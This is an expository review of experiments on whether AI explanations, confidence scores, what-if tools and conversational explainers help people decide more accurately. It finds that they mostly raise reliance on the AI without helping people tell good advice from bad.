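The net effect of explanations depends on how often the AI is right. With 42 correct predictions and 8 mistakes, a loss of about five points on the mistakes cancels a gain of one point on the correct predictions. With a more accurate AI, the gains from explanations would outweigh the losses.

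Participants answered only once, with the AI's recommendation already on the screen, so their RAIR and RSR can't be calculated. The evidence of over-reliance comes instead from comparing groups.

Book reviews were the exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, people who saw reasons for its answer did 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people may have found the AI's mistakes on these reviews obvious and then learned to discount its advice despite the persuasive highlights. They add that other differences between the tasks may have mattered.

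The adaptive explanations partly worked as intended. People agreed with the AI less often when its confidence was low, which is when it made most of its mistakes. But even in the less confident half of the reviews, the AI was right on 18 of 25. Someone who rejected all those predictions would have corrected 7 mistakes and made 18 new ones. Suspicion was not enough, because people still had to work out which low-confidence predictions were wrong. In the more confident half, they had to find one mistake among 25 predictions, with nothing on the screen to indicate it.

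Bansal and colleagues concluded that explanations should inform people instead of merely convincing them. Of the participants who saw expert-written reasons with beer reviews, 70% rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only confidence scores. But the reasons had been chosen to be convincing for each answer, whether it was right or wrong, and accuracy did not significantly improve.

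### Why book reviews gained least

Bansal and colleagues attribute the small gain on books to overlapping errors. Figures from a later re-analysis make it possible to check this. Berger and colleagues, in their comparison of AI advice with a tie-breaking second person, found that unaided people scored 88% on the book reviews, and that a person and the AI disagreed on 22% of them. For beer reviews they disagreed on 30%. Since each review has only two possible answers, these figures and the accuracy scores determine the four groups of cases. Out of 100 reviews, they come to roughly:

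| | Both right | Only AI right | Only person right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer | 68 | 16 | 14 | 2 |
| Books | 75 | 9 | 13 | 3 |

The errors overlapped a little more on books. If people and the AI had made their mistakes independently, they would have shared about two errors in 100 on books and three on beer. The actual overlap was slightly higher than that on books and slightly lower on beer. But the difference in the second column is more important. The AI could correct at most 9 answers in 100 on books, compared with 16 on beer, largely because people made fewer mistakes about books.

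People seem to have handled disagreements with the AI about equally well in the two tasks, settling close to 70% of them correctly in each. If people kept the answers they shared with the AI, a beer team that scored 89 must have settled about 21 of its 30 disagreements correctly, and a book team that scored about 90 must have settled about 15 of 22.

Berger and colleagues' tie-breaking procedure, which uses an independent human opinion, beat AI advice with confidence scores by 2.2 points on book reviews. On beer reviews the difference was only 0.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

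### What participants did with the advice

After the task, participants described how they had used the AI, and Bansal and colleagues classified 409 of the replies. More than 70% of participants in each task considered the AI's advice without following it blindly. Some started with the AI's answer and then read the review. Others, a quarter of the total, made up their own minds first and used the AI as a check.

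The layout probably influenced how people used the AI. In the review tasks, the AI's recommendation sat directly above one of the answer buttons, and the highlights were in the text itself. More people used the AI as a starting point in these tasks. In the LSAT task, the advice was in a separate panel to the right of the question, and more people used it as a later check.

People also relied on the AI more when it was more useful. Only 11% of LSAT participants said they mostly ignored it, compared with 23% for beer and 30% for books, where it was least useful. One book participant stopped taking its advice after two wrong answers, while a beer participant who had made several mistakes alone began following it every time.

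Of the participants who saw explanations, 42% mentioned using them, but only 5% said they used them to check the AI's reasoning, while 9% used the highlights to skim the text faster. Confidence scores were easier to turn into a rule, and some participants accepted any prediction above a certain level, usually between 80% and 100%. Roughly the same proportion of people mentioned using the scores whether or not they also had explanations.

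### How far the result extends

The researchers chose the cases to make the AI and the people equally accurate, so the experiments show that complementary performance is possible but don't measure how common it is. They also removed ambiguous reviews, because accuracy means little when the right answer is unclear. Discussion may be most useful in those cases.

The participants were crowd workers doing tasks that need no training. Bansal and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to experts making serious decisions. The evidence on this point is limited, but in one dataset that Berger and colleagues re-analysed, from dermatologists looking for skin cancer, explanations also did not improve on plain AI advice.

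Immediate feedback made the experiments unusually favourable to learning. A loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower defaults, and never finds out whether the applicants who were refused would have defaulted. Berger and colleagues re-analysed 74 papers and found that teams tended to do well when people received both explanations and feedback. Participants in the Bansal experiments who received both beat the AI, but those who received feedback and only a confidence score beat it by just as much, so the good results may not be due to the explanations.

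The age of the model also matters. RoBERTa could classify a review, and LIME could mark the words that had influenced the classification, but unlike current language models, neither could write an argument.

### Explanations from newer models

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also used LSAT questions, with predictions from ChatGPT-5. It compared the expert explanations from the Bansal experiments with explanations written by ChatGPT-5. Each participant answered ten questions, chosen so that the AI was right on six.

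| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Prediction and expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Prediction and ChatGPT-5 explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

ChatGPT-5's explanations made people more likely to accept good advice and also more likely to catch bad advice, a result missing from the 2021 experiments. Only the group that saw these explanations beat the AI's 60% accuracy, but its members still failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

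A plausible reason for the difference is that ChatGPT-5 was arguing for answers it had chosen itself. When it was wrong, its argument may have contained a real flaw that a careful reader could find. In the earlier study, a researcher wrote the arguments for the wrong options and tried to make them sound as good as those for the right ones. An explanation whose mistakes readers can find would have higher verifiability. However, Cohen and colleagues did not test this, and the two sets of explanations may have differed in other ways.

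The study was also small, with 20 university students in each group. It had no unaided group for the LSAT, so it can't establish complementary performance. The benefit did not extend to visual puzzles, in which Cohen and colleagues asked 100 students to find the missing panel in a pattern. Unaided students scored 24.6%, and students with AI help scored between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding written explanations, heatmaps or probabilities to the AI's prediction made no significant difference.

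A further experiment showed 27 students the AI's answer first and its explanation afterwards. Their accuracy on the visual puzzles rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer, then stayed about the same, at 48.8%, when they saw the explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation.

A larger study of language models produced results closer to the 2021 findings. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions and answers from a fictional AI called Theta. The researchers had prepared the answers in advance using real language models, and half were wrong. Adding an explanation raised agreement with correct answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, but it also raised agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%.

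Some of the explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contained such a contradiction and 83.3% when it did not. As with the LSAT, explanations helped people catch errors more when the errors were visible in them.

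Kim and colleagues found that explanations reduced participants' wish to ask follow-up questions. When Theta gave a correct answer with no explanation or sources, the measured likelihood of asking one was 71.4%. With an explanation, it fell to 28.2%. The drop was almost as large when the answer was wrong, from 65.3% to 27.6%. Participants had no opportunity to ask anything, so these figures record what they said they would do. But they suggest that an explanation can satisfy people's curiosity even when the answer is wrong and they most need to question it. If an interface offers both an explanation and a way to question it, few people may use the second.

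Explanations can also raise accuracy even when they contain no information. Guo and colleagues re-analysed an experiment on fake hotel reviews in which the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people did little better than chance. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI's predictions raised people's accuracy by 10 points, while highlighting random words raised it by 7. Random highlights can't help anyone judge a review, so most of the gain probably came from people following an accurate AI more often.

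*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) studies AI advice based on several types of data, such as text and images. Its review of earlier research concludes that explanations make people follow advice more without helping them tell good advice from bad. The review's evidence includes the Bansal experiments, so its conclusion partly repeats theirs. The LSAT result with ChatGPT-5 is an exception, and a larger study with an unaided group would show how reliable that result is.

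### Do some people benefit more?

Explanations could also have an average effect near zero if they help some people and hurt others. Farmer and Ho (2025), in *Examining Interactions Between User Characteristics and Explanation Modalities on Inducing Complementarity*, found some support for this in a game of guessing geographical locations. The type of explanation that helped teams achieve complementary performance depended on the user's experience and on openness, a personality trait that includes curiosity about new ideas. Farmer and Ho propose tailoring explanations to the user.

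*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) found no clear difference in accuracy or mental effort between people with high and low need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. People who enjoy it might be expected to study explanations more carefully. The AI's stated confidence had a clearer effect, as people relied on the AI more when its confidence was high. Berger and colleagues divided people in five datasets into low, middle and high performers and found no systematic difference in how well the groups told good advice from bad. Those datasets involved advice without explanations, so they don't show whether skilled people make better use of explanations.

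### What Bansal and colleagues wanted to try next

Bansal and colleagues ended with several untested proposals. One was an AI that plays devil's advocate, explaining its doubts even when it agrees with the user. It could do this in a conversation, to avoid presenting everything at once. This is one of the few ideas aimed at errors the person and the AI share. In the beer reviews, however, shared errors made up only about 2 cases in 100, while teams settled about 9 disagreements in 100 the wrong way, so most of the possible improvement lay in handling disagreements better.

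A second proposal was to summarise the evidence for the leading alternatives and let the user ask for more detail about any that seemed worth investigating. A third was to delay the AI's advice until the person had answered, or to explain it only when the person and the AI disagreed, so that people would think for themselves first. Bansal and colleagues point out that this would be slower, and would lose the time some participants had saved by skimming the highlights.

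Bansal's doctoral dissertation, *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making* (2021), develops the first two ideas into "explanatory dialogs", in which the AI would explain itself in several ways, answer follow-up questions and take account of what the user already knew. In the dissertation's example, a user wants to know what one unit inside a bird-recognition model detects. The user looks at the pictures that activate it most, guesses that it detects legs, and asks which parts of a picture matter. The user then asks for a changed picture that would activate the unit even more, and finally asks what would happen if the bird were upside down. In an initial check, the model did fail on upside-down birds.

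Bansal planned to compare such dialogues with static explanations and with confidence scores, which had proved hard to beat. The planned measures included whether users could predict the model's outputs and detect its errors, and whether what they learned was worth the extra time and effort.

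## Changing the inputs to see how the prediction moves

A what-if tool lets the user change the AI's inputs and see whether the prediction changes. Suppose an AI predicts "not credit worthy" for an applicant who has no credit history and wants to borrow $20,000. The loan officer halves the loan, and the prediction stays the same. The officer then restores the original amount and changes the credit history to "yes", and the prediction flips. The missing credit history seems to have decided this case rather than the size of the loan, at least between $10,000 and $20,000.

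These experiments are easy to run, but changing one fact at a time can miss facts that matter only in combination. For example, a smaller loan might have flipped the prediction if the officer had also raised the income. The form has eleven facts, so nobody can try every combination, and the officer has to guess which edits are worth making.

The officer still doesn't know whether the prediction is wrong. To find out, the officer needs information from outside the tool, for example that the applicant moved from abroad last year and always repaid loans there.

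### Knowing where the model fails

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, distinguish between a model's decision boundary, which separates the cases it would approve from those it would refuse, and its error boundary, which separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. They use "mental model" to mean a user's belief about the error boundary, or which cases the AI can handle. A what-if tool reveals the decision boundary, but users need to know the error boundary to catch mistakes.

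Researchers studied how people learn an AI's error boundary with a game set on an assembly line. An AI called Marvin judged whether each object was defective. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct judgement and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also press a button that gave the right answer but earned nothing, so accepting paid off only if Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. The researchers chose the rule for defects at random, so players could do well only by learning when Marvin failed.

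Players improved with practice, but slowly. In one game, Marvin always failed on small circles. One player learned to reject small red circles after losing money on one, but kept accepting small blue ones. The player made most of their mistakes in the first 45 rounds, before working out that colour didn't matter. A mental model can also be too broad. A player who rejected Marvin's advice on every small shape would have avoided its mistakes but also rejected a lot of good advice. Players did better when one simple rule, such as "red and square", described all of Marvin's errors than when two rules were needed. They generally did worse as the number of visible features grew.

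These players found out after every round whether Marvin had been right. Users of a what-if tool get no such feedback, because an edited case has no real outcome. The loan officer can see what the AI would predict for an imaginary applicant with a credit history, but nobody can know whether that applicant would have repaid. Users can spot an error this way only if they already know enough to see that the new prediction makes no sense. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) takes a more direct approach, in which developers test the AI and tell users how well it performs on particular groups of cases.

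### Defendants and biographies

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested whether a what-if tool makes teams more accurate. They used three tasks:

- **Pretrial release (the ICPSR dataset).** Participants predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of release before trial, by being arrested again or missing court. They saw seven facts, including age, race, prior arrests and type of offence.
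- **Reoffending (the COMPAS dataset).** Participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, again from seven facts.
- **Professions (the BIOS dataset).** Participants read a short online biography and decided whether its subject was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor.

Liu and colleagues suspected that earlier experiments had made it too hard for people to contribute, because researchers usually test an AI on cases similar to its training data, where it performs best. People might have more to add on "out-of-distribution" cases, which differ from the training data. To create such cases, Liu and colleagues trained the pretrial model only on defendants aged 25 or over, the reoffending model on those aged 26 or over, and the profession model on biographies of at least 281 characters. Each participant then judged ten cases similar to the training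 data and ten out-of-distribution cases, which involved younger defendants or shorter biographies.

All the models were linear, meaning they made a prediction by adding up a weight for each fact or word. The static display showed the AI's prediction and used colours to show which facts or words counted for or against it. The interactive version also listed the weight of each fact and added a second copy of the defendant's profile that the user could edit, with sliders for numbers such as age and buttons or menus for the rest. In the profession task, users could delete any word by clicking on it and see whether the prediction changed.

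Each task had 1,296 participants from Mechanical Turk, with 216 in each of six conditions. One group had no AI help. Two groups trained with the static display, then one made its decisions with that display and the other without help. The remaining three trained with the interactive version, then one decided without help, one with the static display and one with the interactive version. Liu and colleagues separated training from use because, ideally, people would learn the model's patterns in training and no longer need help. Training consisted of five or six examples, and participants learned the true answer after each one.

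This is how accurate people without help and the AI were:

| Task | Person, familiar cases | AI, familiar cases | Person, unfamiliar cases | AI, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Professions | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

Participants saw different random cases, and some sets were easier than others. Liu and colleagues therefore measured "accuracy gain", the team's accuracy minus the AI's accuracy on the same cases. If a participant got 12 of 20 cases right and the AI got 13, the gain would be −5 percentage points.

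### More useful, but no more accurate

No team achieved complementary performance. On familiar cases, accuracy gain was negative in every condition of every task. On unfamiliar cases, it was still clearly negative in the task about professions. It was sometimes slightly positive in the two tasks about defendants, but never by more than chance could explain.

As Liu and colleagues had expected, the accuracy gap between people and the AI was smaller on unfamiliar cases, but the table shows that this was also true for people working without the AI. In the pretrial task, unaided people went from 7.5 points behind the AI on familiar cases to 0.9 points ahead on unfamiliar ones, because the AI's accuracy fell by about 13 points and theirs by 5. People who saw the AI's predictions matched fewer of its wrong ones on unfamiliar pretrial cases, but so did people who never saw a prediction, so there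 is little sign that the tool helped people spot the AI's errors.

Making the explanations interactive did not reliably change accuracy in any task. In the two tasks about defendants, no form of help reliably improved accuracy. In the profession task, seeing the AI's predictions while deciding generally did.

The what-if tool also did not reduce over-reliance. In the pretrial task, people who had it throughout agreed with wrong predictions more than any other group, although the difference from the static display could be due to chance. On familiar cases, this group agreed with the AI significantly more often when it was wrong than when it was right.

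Even so, in both tasks about defendants, people with the interactive version were more likely to call the AI's help useful, so a team that relied on user feedback would have concluded that the tool worked. People who had it also spent longer on the task, with a median of about 12 minutes, compared with 7 in the other conditions.

### How people used the console

A pilot study suggests why the tool helped so little. Liu and colleagues watched 15 people, recruited through university mailing lists, think aloud over video calls while they worked on the pretrial and profession tasks. Some barely used the interactive console unless prompted, while others played with it for a long time. One participant said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." Another used it on the first few examples to see where the AI's decisions changed, then felt no need for it.

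The researchers responded by adding an animated example and a counter showing how many cases the user had tried the console on. These additions might make people use the console more, but they don't show users which edit would reveal a mistake.

Participants also found it hard to tell whether a pattern that clashed with their intuition was an error. The pretrial model treated a violent offence as a sign that the defendant would comply with the terms of release. One participant thought this was the wrong way round, but Liu and colleagues suggest that people facing serious charges may be more careful because they have more to lose. The model treated drug offences as a sign that the defendant would not comply, and another participant overrode it because drug offences seemed minor.

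### When editing confirms what people already believe

After the tasks about defendants, participants named the three facts that most influenced their own predictions. Liu and colleagues compared people who used the interactive version, in training or throughout, with people who saw only static explanations.

In the pretrial task, the interactive group chose age and type of offence more often. It was less likely to choose previous failure to appear in court, prior arrests or prior convictions, the three facts most strongly correlated with the true outcome. In the reoffending task, the interactive group chose race and sex more often and the seriousness of the charge less often.

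Liu and colleagues suggest that interactive explanations may reinforce people's existing biases. For example, someone who already believes that young defendants are dangerous might move the age slider first, see the prediction change, take that as confirmation, and never test prior convictions. Users choose which inputs to change, so they will mostly learn about the ones they already thought were important.

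This evidence is preliminary because it comes from an exploratory analysis of what people reported, and Liu and colleagues didn't measure participants' beliefs beforehand. Race was also among the three facts most strongly correlated with reoffending in that dataset, so choosing it was not necessarily a statistical mistake, even if there are ethical objections to using it. Liu and colleagues included race and gender to see how people would use them, but advise against including them in a deployed system.

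In the pretrial task, people who kept the interactive version while deciding disagreed with the AI less often than people who had it only in training. When they did disagree, they were wrong more often, but this difference was not statistically significant.

### Why comparable accuracy was not enough

In the 2021 experiments by Bansal and colleagues, teams were more accurate than either the person or the AI alone when the two were about equally accurate. The tasks about defendants roughly met that condition. The accuracy gap between people and the AI was about as wide on familiar cases as on the LSAT questions, and it was less than two points on unfamiliar cases.

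People and the AI were about equally accurate on the unfamiliar pretrial cases, which left plenty of room for a team to do better than either alone, but people lacked a way to tell which of them was right. As a rough calculation, if they made their mistakes independently, then out of 100 cases both would be right on about 31, only the AI on 24, only the person on 25, and neither on 20. A team that settled every disagreement correctly would score 80, while one that tossed a coin would score about 55, the same as either member alone.

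Liu and colleagues point to a difference between the tasks that may explain this. In some tasks, an AI imitates a judgement people can already make, such as whether a review is positive. In others, it looks for patterns that predict something nobody can observe yet. A person who disagrees with the AI about a beer review can reread it, and one who disagrees about an LSAT question can work through the logic. But even a careful reading of seven facts about a defendant can't show whether that person will miss a court date. Editing those facts produces more predictions but gives the person using the AI no way to check them, so the explanation has low verifiability.

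Participants also saw only the seven facts the model used, so they had no information that the AI lacked. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor who knows whether a patient takes their medication when the electronic records do not show it. A judge who has met the defendant may have similar knowledge. The crowd workers also had only a few training examples to help them learn where the model failed, while participants in the 2021 experiments got feedback after every answer.

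In the profession task, people did have relevant knowledge, and they overrode wrong predictions more often than in the tasks about defendants. But the AI was about 20 points more accurate on familiar cases and 8 points more accurate on unfamiliar ones, so they had less to correct. None of these explanations has been tested directly, because the tasks differ in several ways at once. Testing them would require giving some people extra information or feedback on the same defendants.

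### Understanding the model without deciding better

What-if tools seem to help people understand a model. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) asked 199 people to study an algorithm that rated applicants to a university master's programme from "strong reject" to "strong accept". Some could change an applicant's test scores and other details and watch the decision change, while others browsed a fixed set of applicants. Half of each group also saw a chart of how the algorithm added up its score. A control group saw only a list of the details the algorithm considered.

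Everyone then took a 12-question quiz. Some questions asked which of two changes would help an applicant more, and others asked how the algorithm would rate a given applicant. A few concerned applicant details whose names the researchers had hidden, so participants couldn't rely on common sense about what universities want. The control group averaged 4.6 correct answers. People who could change the inputs got about two more right than people with static explanations, and seeing the chart added about one more correct answer. Changing the inputs also took almost five minutes longer and had no effect on trust.

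The quiz measured how well people could predict the algorithm's output, including any mistakes it made. Someone could answer all 12 questions correctly without knowing which applicants the algorithm had misjudged. Participants never decided whom to admit, so the experiment can't show whether their better understanding would have made their decisions more accurate.

*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) measured understanding and accuracy separately. In the study, 236 people estimated Dutch house prices with help from an AI. One group saw only the AI's predictions, and a second also saw SHAP weights. A third saw a counterfactual with exact values, such as how much smaller the house would have to be for the AI to predict €50,000 less. A fourth saw a range of values for each feature instead. Participants could not edit anything.

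For the first 20 houses, the people who saw ranges estimated prices more accurately than those who saw only predictions. The other two groups showed no significant improvement, and no type of explanation was significantly better than another. For the next 20 houses, participants estimated both the price and the AI's prediction before seeing either. The explanations made no difference to either estimate.

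Participants then chose, for each of 30 houses, whether to estimate the price themselves or let the AI do it. Those who had seen ranges chose the AI more often, unless the researchers had hidden some of the facts about the house. People tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves, so following the AI was often sensible. People who saw ranges may have made better estimates in the first part simply because they stayed closer to the AI's predictions. Röber and colleagues interpret those estimates as a sign of better understanding, but the participants were no better than the control group at predicting the AI's estimates. Since the researchers didn't vary the AI's accuracy, the experiment can't show whether people would have followed a bad model just as readily.

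### Counterfactuals and scepticism

Counterfactuals might instead help by making people stop and think. In *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, Lee and Chew (2023) tested this with seven therapists and ten people without training. Participants watched videos of stroke patients raising a hand to the mouth, as if drinking, and rated the quality of the movement. Each decision had two stages, and participants gave their first rating from the video alone.

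Each participant rated eight cases with a chart of the three measurements that most influenced the AI's rating, and eight with the same chart plus written counterfactuals. These described, for example, how much smaller certain joint angles would have to be for the AI to rate the patient's range of motion as limited instead of full. As in the house-price experiment, participants could only read the counterfactuals. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was wrong in five of every eight.

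With counterfactuals, participants agreed with fewer of the AI's wrong ratings, but also with fewer of its right ones:

| | Drop in agreement when the AI was wrong | Drop in agreement when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 11 of 35 cases | 6 of 21 cases |
| Untrained participants | 28 of 50 cases | 4 of 30 cases |

The therapists' agreement with the AI fell by about 31 percentage points when it was wrong and 29 when it was right. They became more sceptical in general, with little sign that they got better at telling the AI's good ratings from its bad ones. The scepticism helped here because the AI was usually wrong. If agreement fell by the same amounts with an AI that was right more than about 52% of the time, the therapists would make fewer correct decisions.

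The untrained participants seem to have become more selective, but the benefit was smaller by another measure. Lee and Chew also compared participants' final ratings with their own first ratings, using the F1 score, an accuracy measure that counts both false alarms and misses. When the AI was wrong, seeing its rating lowered the untrained participants' score by 18.0 points with the chart alone and by 14.0 with counterfactuals. The therapists' score fell by 8.6 points with the chart alone and by 2.8 with counterfactuals. Counterfactuals reduced the harm from bad advice but did not eliminate it, and the average decision took 75 seconds instead of 57.

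Participants rated their trust in the AI at about 74 out of 100 with the chart alone and 45 with counterfactuals. Lee and Chew note that 45 is much closer to the AI's accuracy of 37.5% on these cases, and suggest that counterfactuals may help people estimate how accurate a model is. But anything that made people trust the AI less, including a confusing display, would have moved their ratings in the same direction. Some participants found the written counterfactuals confusing, and participants overall found that version more frustrating to use. Repeating the experiment with an AI that is usually right would show whether counterfactuals bring trust closer to the AI's accuracy or just lower it.

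## Asking the AI to explain its prediction in conversation

With a what-if tool, the user has to know which input to change. A conversational explainer instead lets the user type a question, such as why the AI rejected an applicant, and finds a method that can answer it.

Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, describe an early system of this kind. TalkToModel works with models that classify rows of a table, such as loan applications. Suppose the officer is again looking at the applicant who has no credit history and wants $20,000. The officer types, "What if they borrowed 10,000 instead?" The system answers in three steps:

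1. A language model translates the question into a short program, using a fixed list of operations. This question needs three: "filter" to select the applicant, "change" to set the loan to 10,000, and "predict".
2. The system runs the program on the prediction model, which again gives "not credit worthy".
3. The system puts the result into a prewritten sentence, for example that with a loan amount of 10,000 the model predicts "not credit worthy".

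If the officer then types, "And with a credit history?", another operation looks up the previous filter, so the officer doesn't have to name the applicant again.

A "why" question is harder to answer, because methods such as LIME and SHAP can rank the same facts differently. TalkToModel generates several explanations, slightly alters the facts that each ranks highest, and keeps the explanation whose top facts change the prediction most. This tests only how well the explanation fits the model.

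The translation step can go wrong. On 200 test questions about a German credit dataset, the best version of TalkToModel produced exactly the right program 63.5% of the time. Newer systems hand more of the work to a language model. *SimXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces TalkToModel's translator and prewritten sentences with a single language model that chooses a function, runs it and writes the answer. This makes follow-up questions easier to handle, but the language model can add things that the function didn't return. On two sets of test questions, 93.6% and 91.5% of its answers stuck to the function's output. Nguyen and colleagues stress that such answers can still mislead if the explanation method describes the prediction model poorly.

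In both designs, a separate model makes the prediction, so an officer can't change it by objecting. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user regardless of the truth, can appear only in the wording of the replies.

### Finding facts about the model

People find facts about a model more easily by asking for them in conversation than by using a dashboard. Slack and colleagues gave 45 healthcare workers multiple-choice questions about a model that predicts diabetes, such as whether glucose mattered more than age in its prediction for a particular patient. Each person used the conversational system TalkToModel for half the questions and a point-and-click dashboard for the other half. Of the questions they answered, they got 91.8% right with TalkToModel and 66.1% with the dashboard. They also gave up less often with TalkToModel. If unanswered questions count as wrong, the scores are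 about 79% and 49%. The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard.

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the exercise with 30 members of the public, comparing the original TalkToModel with their own version, which used the same explanation methods. Participants answered 92.1% of questions correctly with the new version, compared with 59.0% with the original, and needed about half as many turns per correct answer. Some questions required follow-ups, which the original often misinterpreted.

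Like the university admissions quiz, these questions tested knowledge of the model. Nobody in either study diagnosed a patient.

### Ten loan decisions

The loan experiment by He and colleagues, described at the start, did test decisions. Its 306 participants each judged ten applications in two stages. The AI was right on seven of the ten. In a pilot study, 20 people without the AI were right about 60% of the time.

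There were five conditions, with 61 or 62 people in each:

- No explanation: participants saw only the AI's prediction.
- Dashboard: they could also open five kinds of explanation in separate tabs. These were SHAP weights, a counterfactual, a what-if tool, a chart of how one fact affects predictions in general, and a decision tree showing steps that lead to the prediction.
- Scripted chatbot: it offered the same five explanations, which participants requested with buttons and menus.
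- Steered chatbot: it also drew attention to the three facts that the participant had named as most important in the first stage, and showed how they figured in the AI's explanation. The idea comes from "evaluative AI", a proposal that AI should offer evidence for and against a person's own view.
- Language-model chatbot: participants could type anything, and GPT-4 chose among the five explanations and put the results into words.

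The two columns on predictions followed are calculated from the published averages for accuracy and agreement. The times are averages for the whole session.

| Condition | Accuracy | RAIR | RSR | Right predictions followed (of 7) | Wrong predictions followed (of 3) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 62% | 35% | 57% | 5.3 | 2.1 | 22 |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% | 6.1 | 2.6 | 34 |
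| Scripted chatbot | 67% | 60% | 23% | 6.3 | 2.6 | 52 |
| Steered chatbot | 64% | 52% | 26% | 6.0 | 2.6 | 45 |
| Language-model chatbot | 63% | 48% | 11% | 6.1 | 2.8 | 62 |

No group's average accuracy reached the AI's 70%. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.059).

Reliance changed much more than accuracy. When the AI was wrong, people who saw no explanation kept 57% of their correct answers, compared with 29% for those who used the dashboard and 11% for those who used the language-model chatbot. All four explanation formats lowered RSR significantly, and the language-model chatbot lowered it significantly more than the dashboard did. RAIR rose in all four groups, but in the pairwise tests only the scripted chatbot differed from no explanation, and the overall test for RAIR (p = 0.026) did not meet the stricter threshold of 0.0125 that He and colleagues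 had set for their hypotheses. Accuracy changed less because the gains from following good advice largely offset the losses from abandoning correct answers.

The explanations did not help people tell right predictions from wrong ones. With the language-model chatbot, people followed about 87% of the right predictions and 93% of the wrong ones, or 89% overall. They scored about 63%, three points less than if they had agreed with the AI on a random 89% of cases. The scripted chatbot's users agreed equally often and scored one point more than random agreement would have given them. Without explanations, people followed 76% of the right predictions and 70% of the wrong ones, so they were slightly more likely to follow the AI when it was right.

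These figures rest on only three wrong predictions, two of which the model made with high confidence. Each person's RSR depends on at most three cases, and different applications might have given different results. He and colleagues also added the language-model condition after registering their plan for the other four, and recruited its participants separately, so comparisons between that chatbot and the other groups are weaker evidence than comparisons among the first four.

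### Did the chatbots improve understanding?

Participants' ratings of their own understanding of the AI did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the two scripted chatbots. The body of the paper acknowledges this and describes the chatbot's advantage as slight, but according to the abstract, the conversational interface can give users a better understanding of the AI than the dashboard can. This stronger claim has spread, and Nguyen and colleagues cite the experiment among their evidence that conversation helps people understand models.

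He and colleagues also used an objective measure, comparing the three facts each participant named as most important with the SHAP ranking for the same prediction. Users of the language-model chatbot matched the ranking significantly less closely than each of the other three groups with explanations, even though they had the most freedom to ask questions and spent the longest.

This is an odd measure of understanding, though, because a loan officer who knows exactly why the AI refused an applicant but rejects those reasons would name different facts and get a low score. This may partly explain why people with higher scores agreed with the AI more often across the experiment (a correlation of 0.47).

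The results on trust were also modest. People with the dashboard or a scripted chatbot found the AI more understandable and predictable than people without explanations did, but the chatbots had no significant advantage over the dashboard.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

He and colleagues suggest that the explanations made people overestimate how well they understood the AI, an error psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, who named the illusion in 2002, found that people rated their understanding of everyday devices such as zips lower after trying to explain in detail how the devices work. He and colleagues suggest that a fluent chatbot strengthens the illusion, and that people who think they have understood the AI's reasoning stop checking its answer.

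Some of the evidence is consistent with this. People who felt the explanations had improved their understanding of the important facts tended to have a lower RSR (correlation of −0.29). The language-model chatbot had the lowest RSR and the worst match with the model's reasons.

But the experiment was not designed to test the illusion, and some of its results don't fit this account well. Objective understanding had almost the same correlation with RSR (−0.30) as felt understanding. If false understanding were the problem, real understanding should protect people, unless the measure of objective understanding mostly captures agreement with the model. Users of the language-model chatbot also tended to trust the AI a little less than the other groups with explanations, although this difference was not significant. People already inclined to trust automated systems reported more understanding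 and had a lower RSR, so this disposition could explain some of the link between felt understanding and RSR.

A direct test would use Rozenblit and Keil's method. After using the chatbot, some participants would have to explain how the AI reached its prediction before giving their final answer. If the illusion is the cause, these participants should become less confident in their understanding and keep more of their own correct answers.

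Persuasion may be a simpler explanation. An explanation of why a model made a prediction mostly gives reasons for that prediction, and a language model words them well. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who read explanations written by a language model relied on the AI's predictions more, but their average accuracy did not improve. Their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on right ones. Fewer people outperformed the AI when the explanations were persuasive than when they were neutral or absent. A similar pattern can therefore appear without conversation. This doesn't rule out the illusion, because persuasive text might work by creating one.

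The chat logs point to another possible route, in which people took the chatbot's replies as independent support for a prediction it was only there to explain. The 61 people with the language-model chatbot sent 1,946 messages, about three per decision. Roughly 40% were based on questions the interface suggested. In others, people sought a second verdict by asking for the chatbot's opinion, for example whether it thought the applicant was creditworthy.

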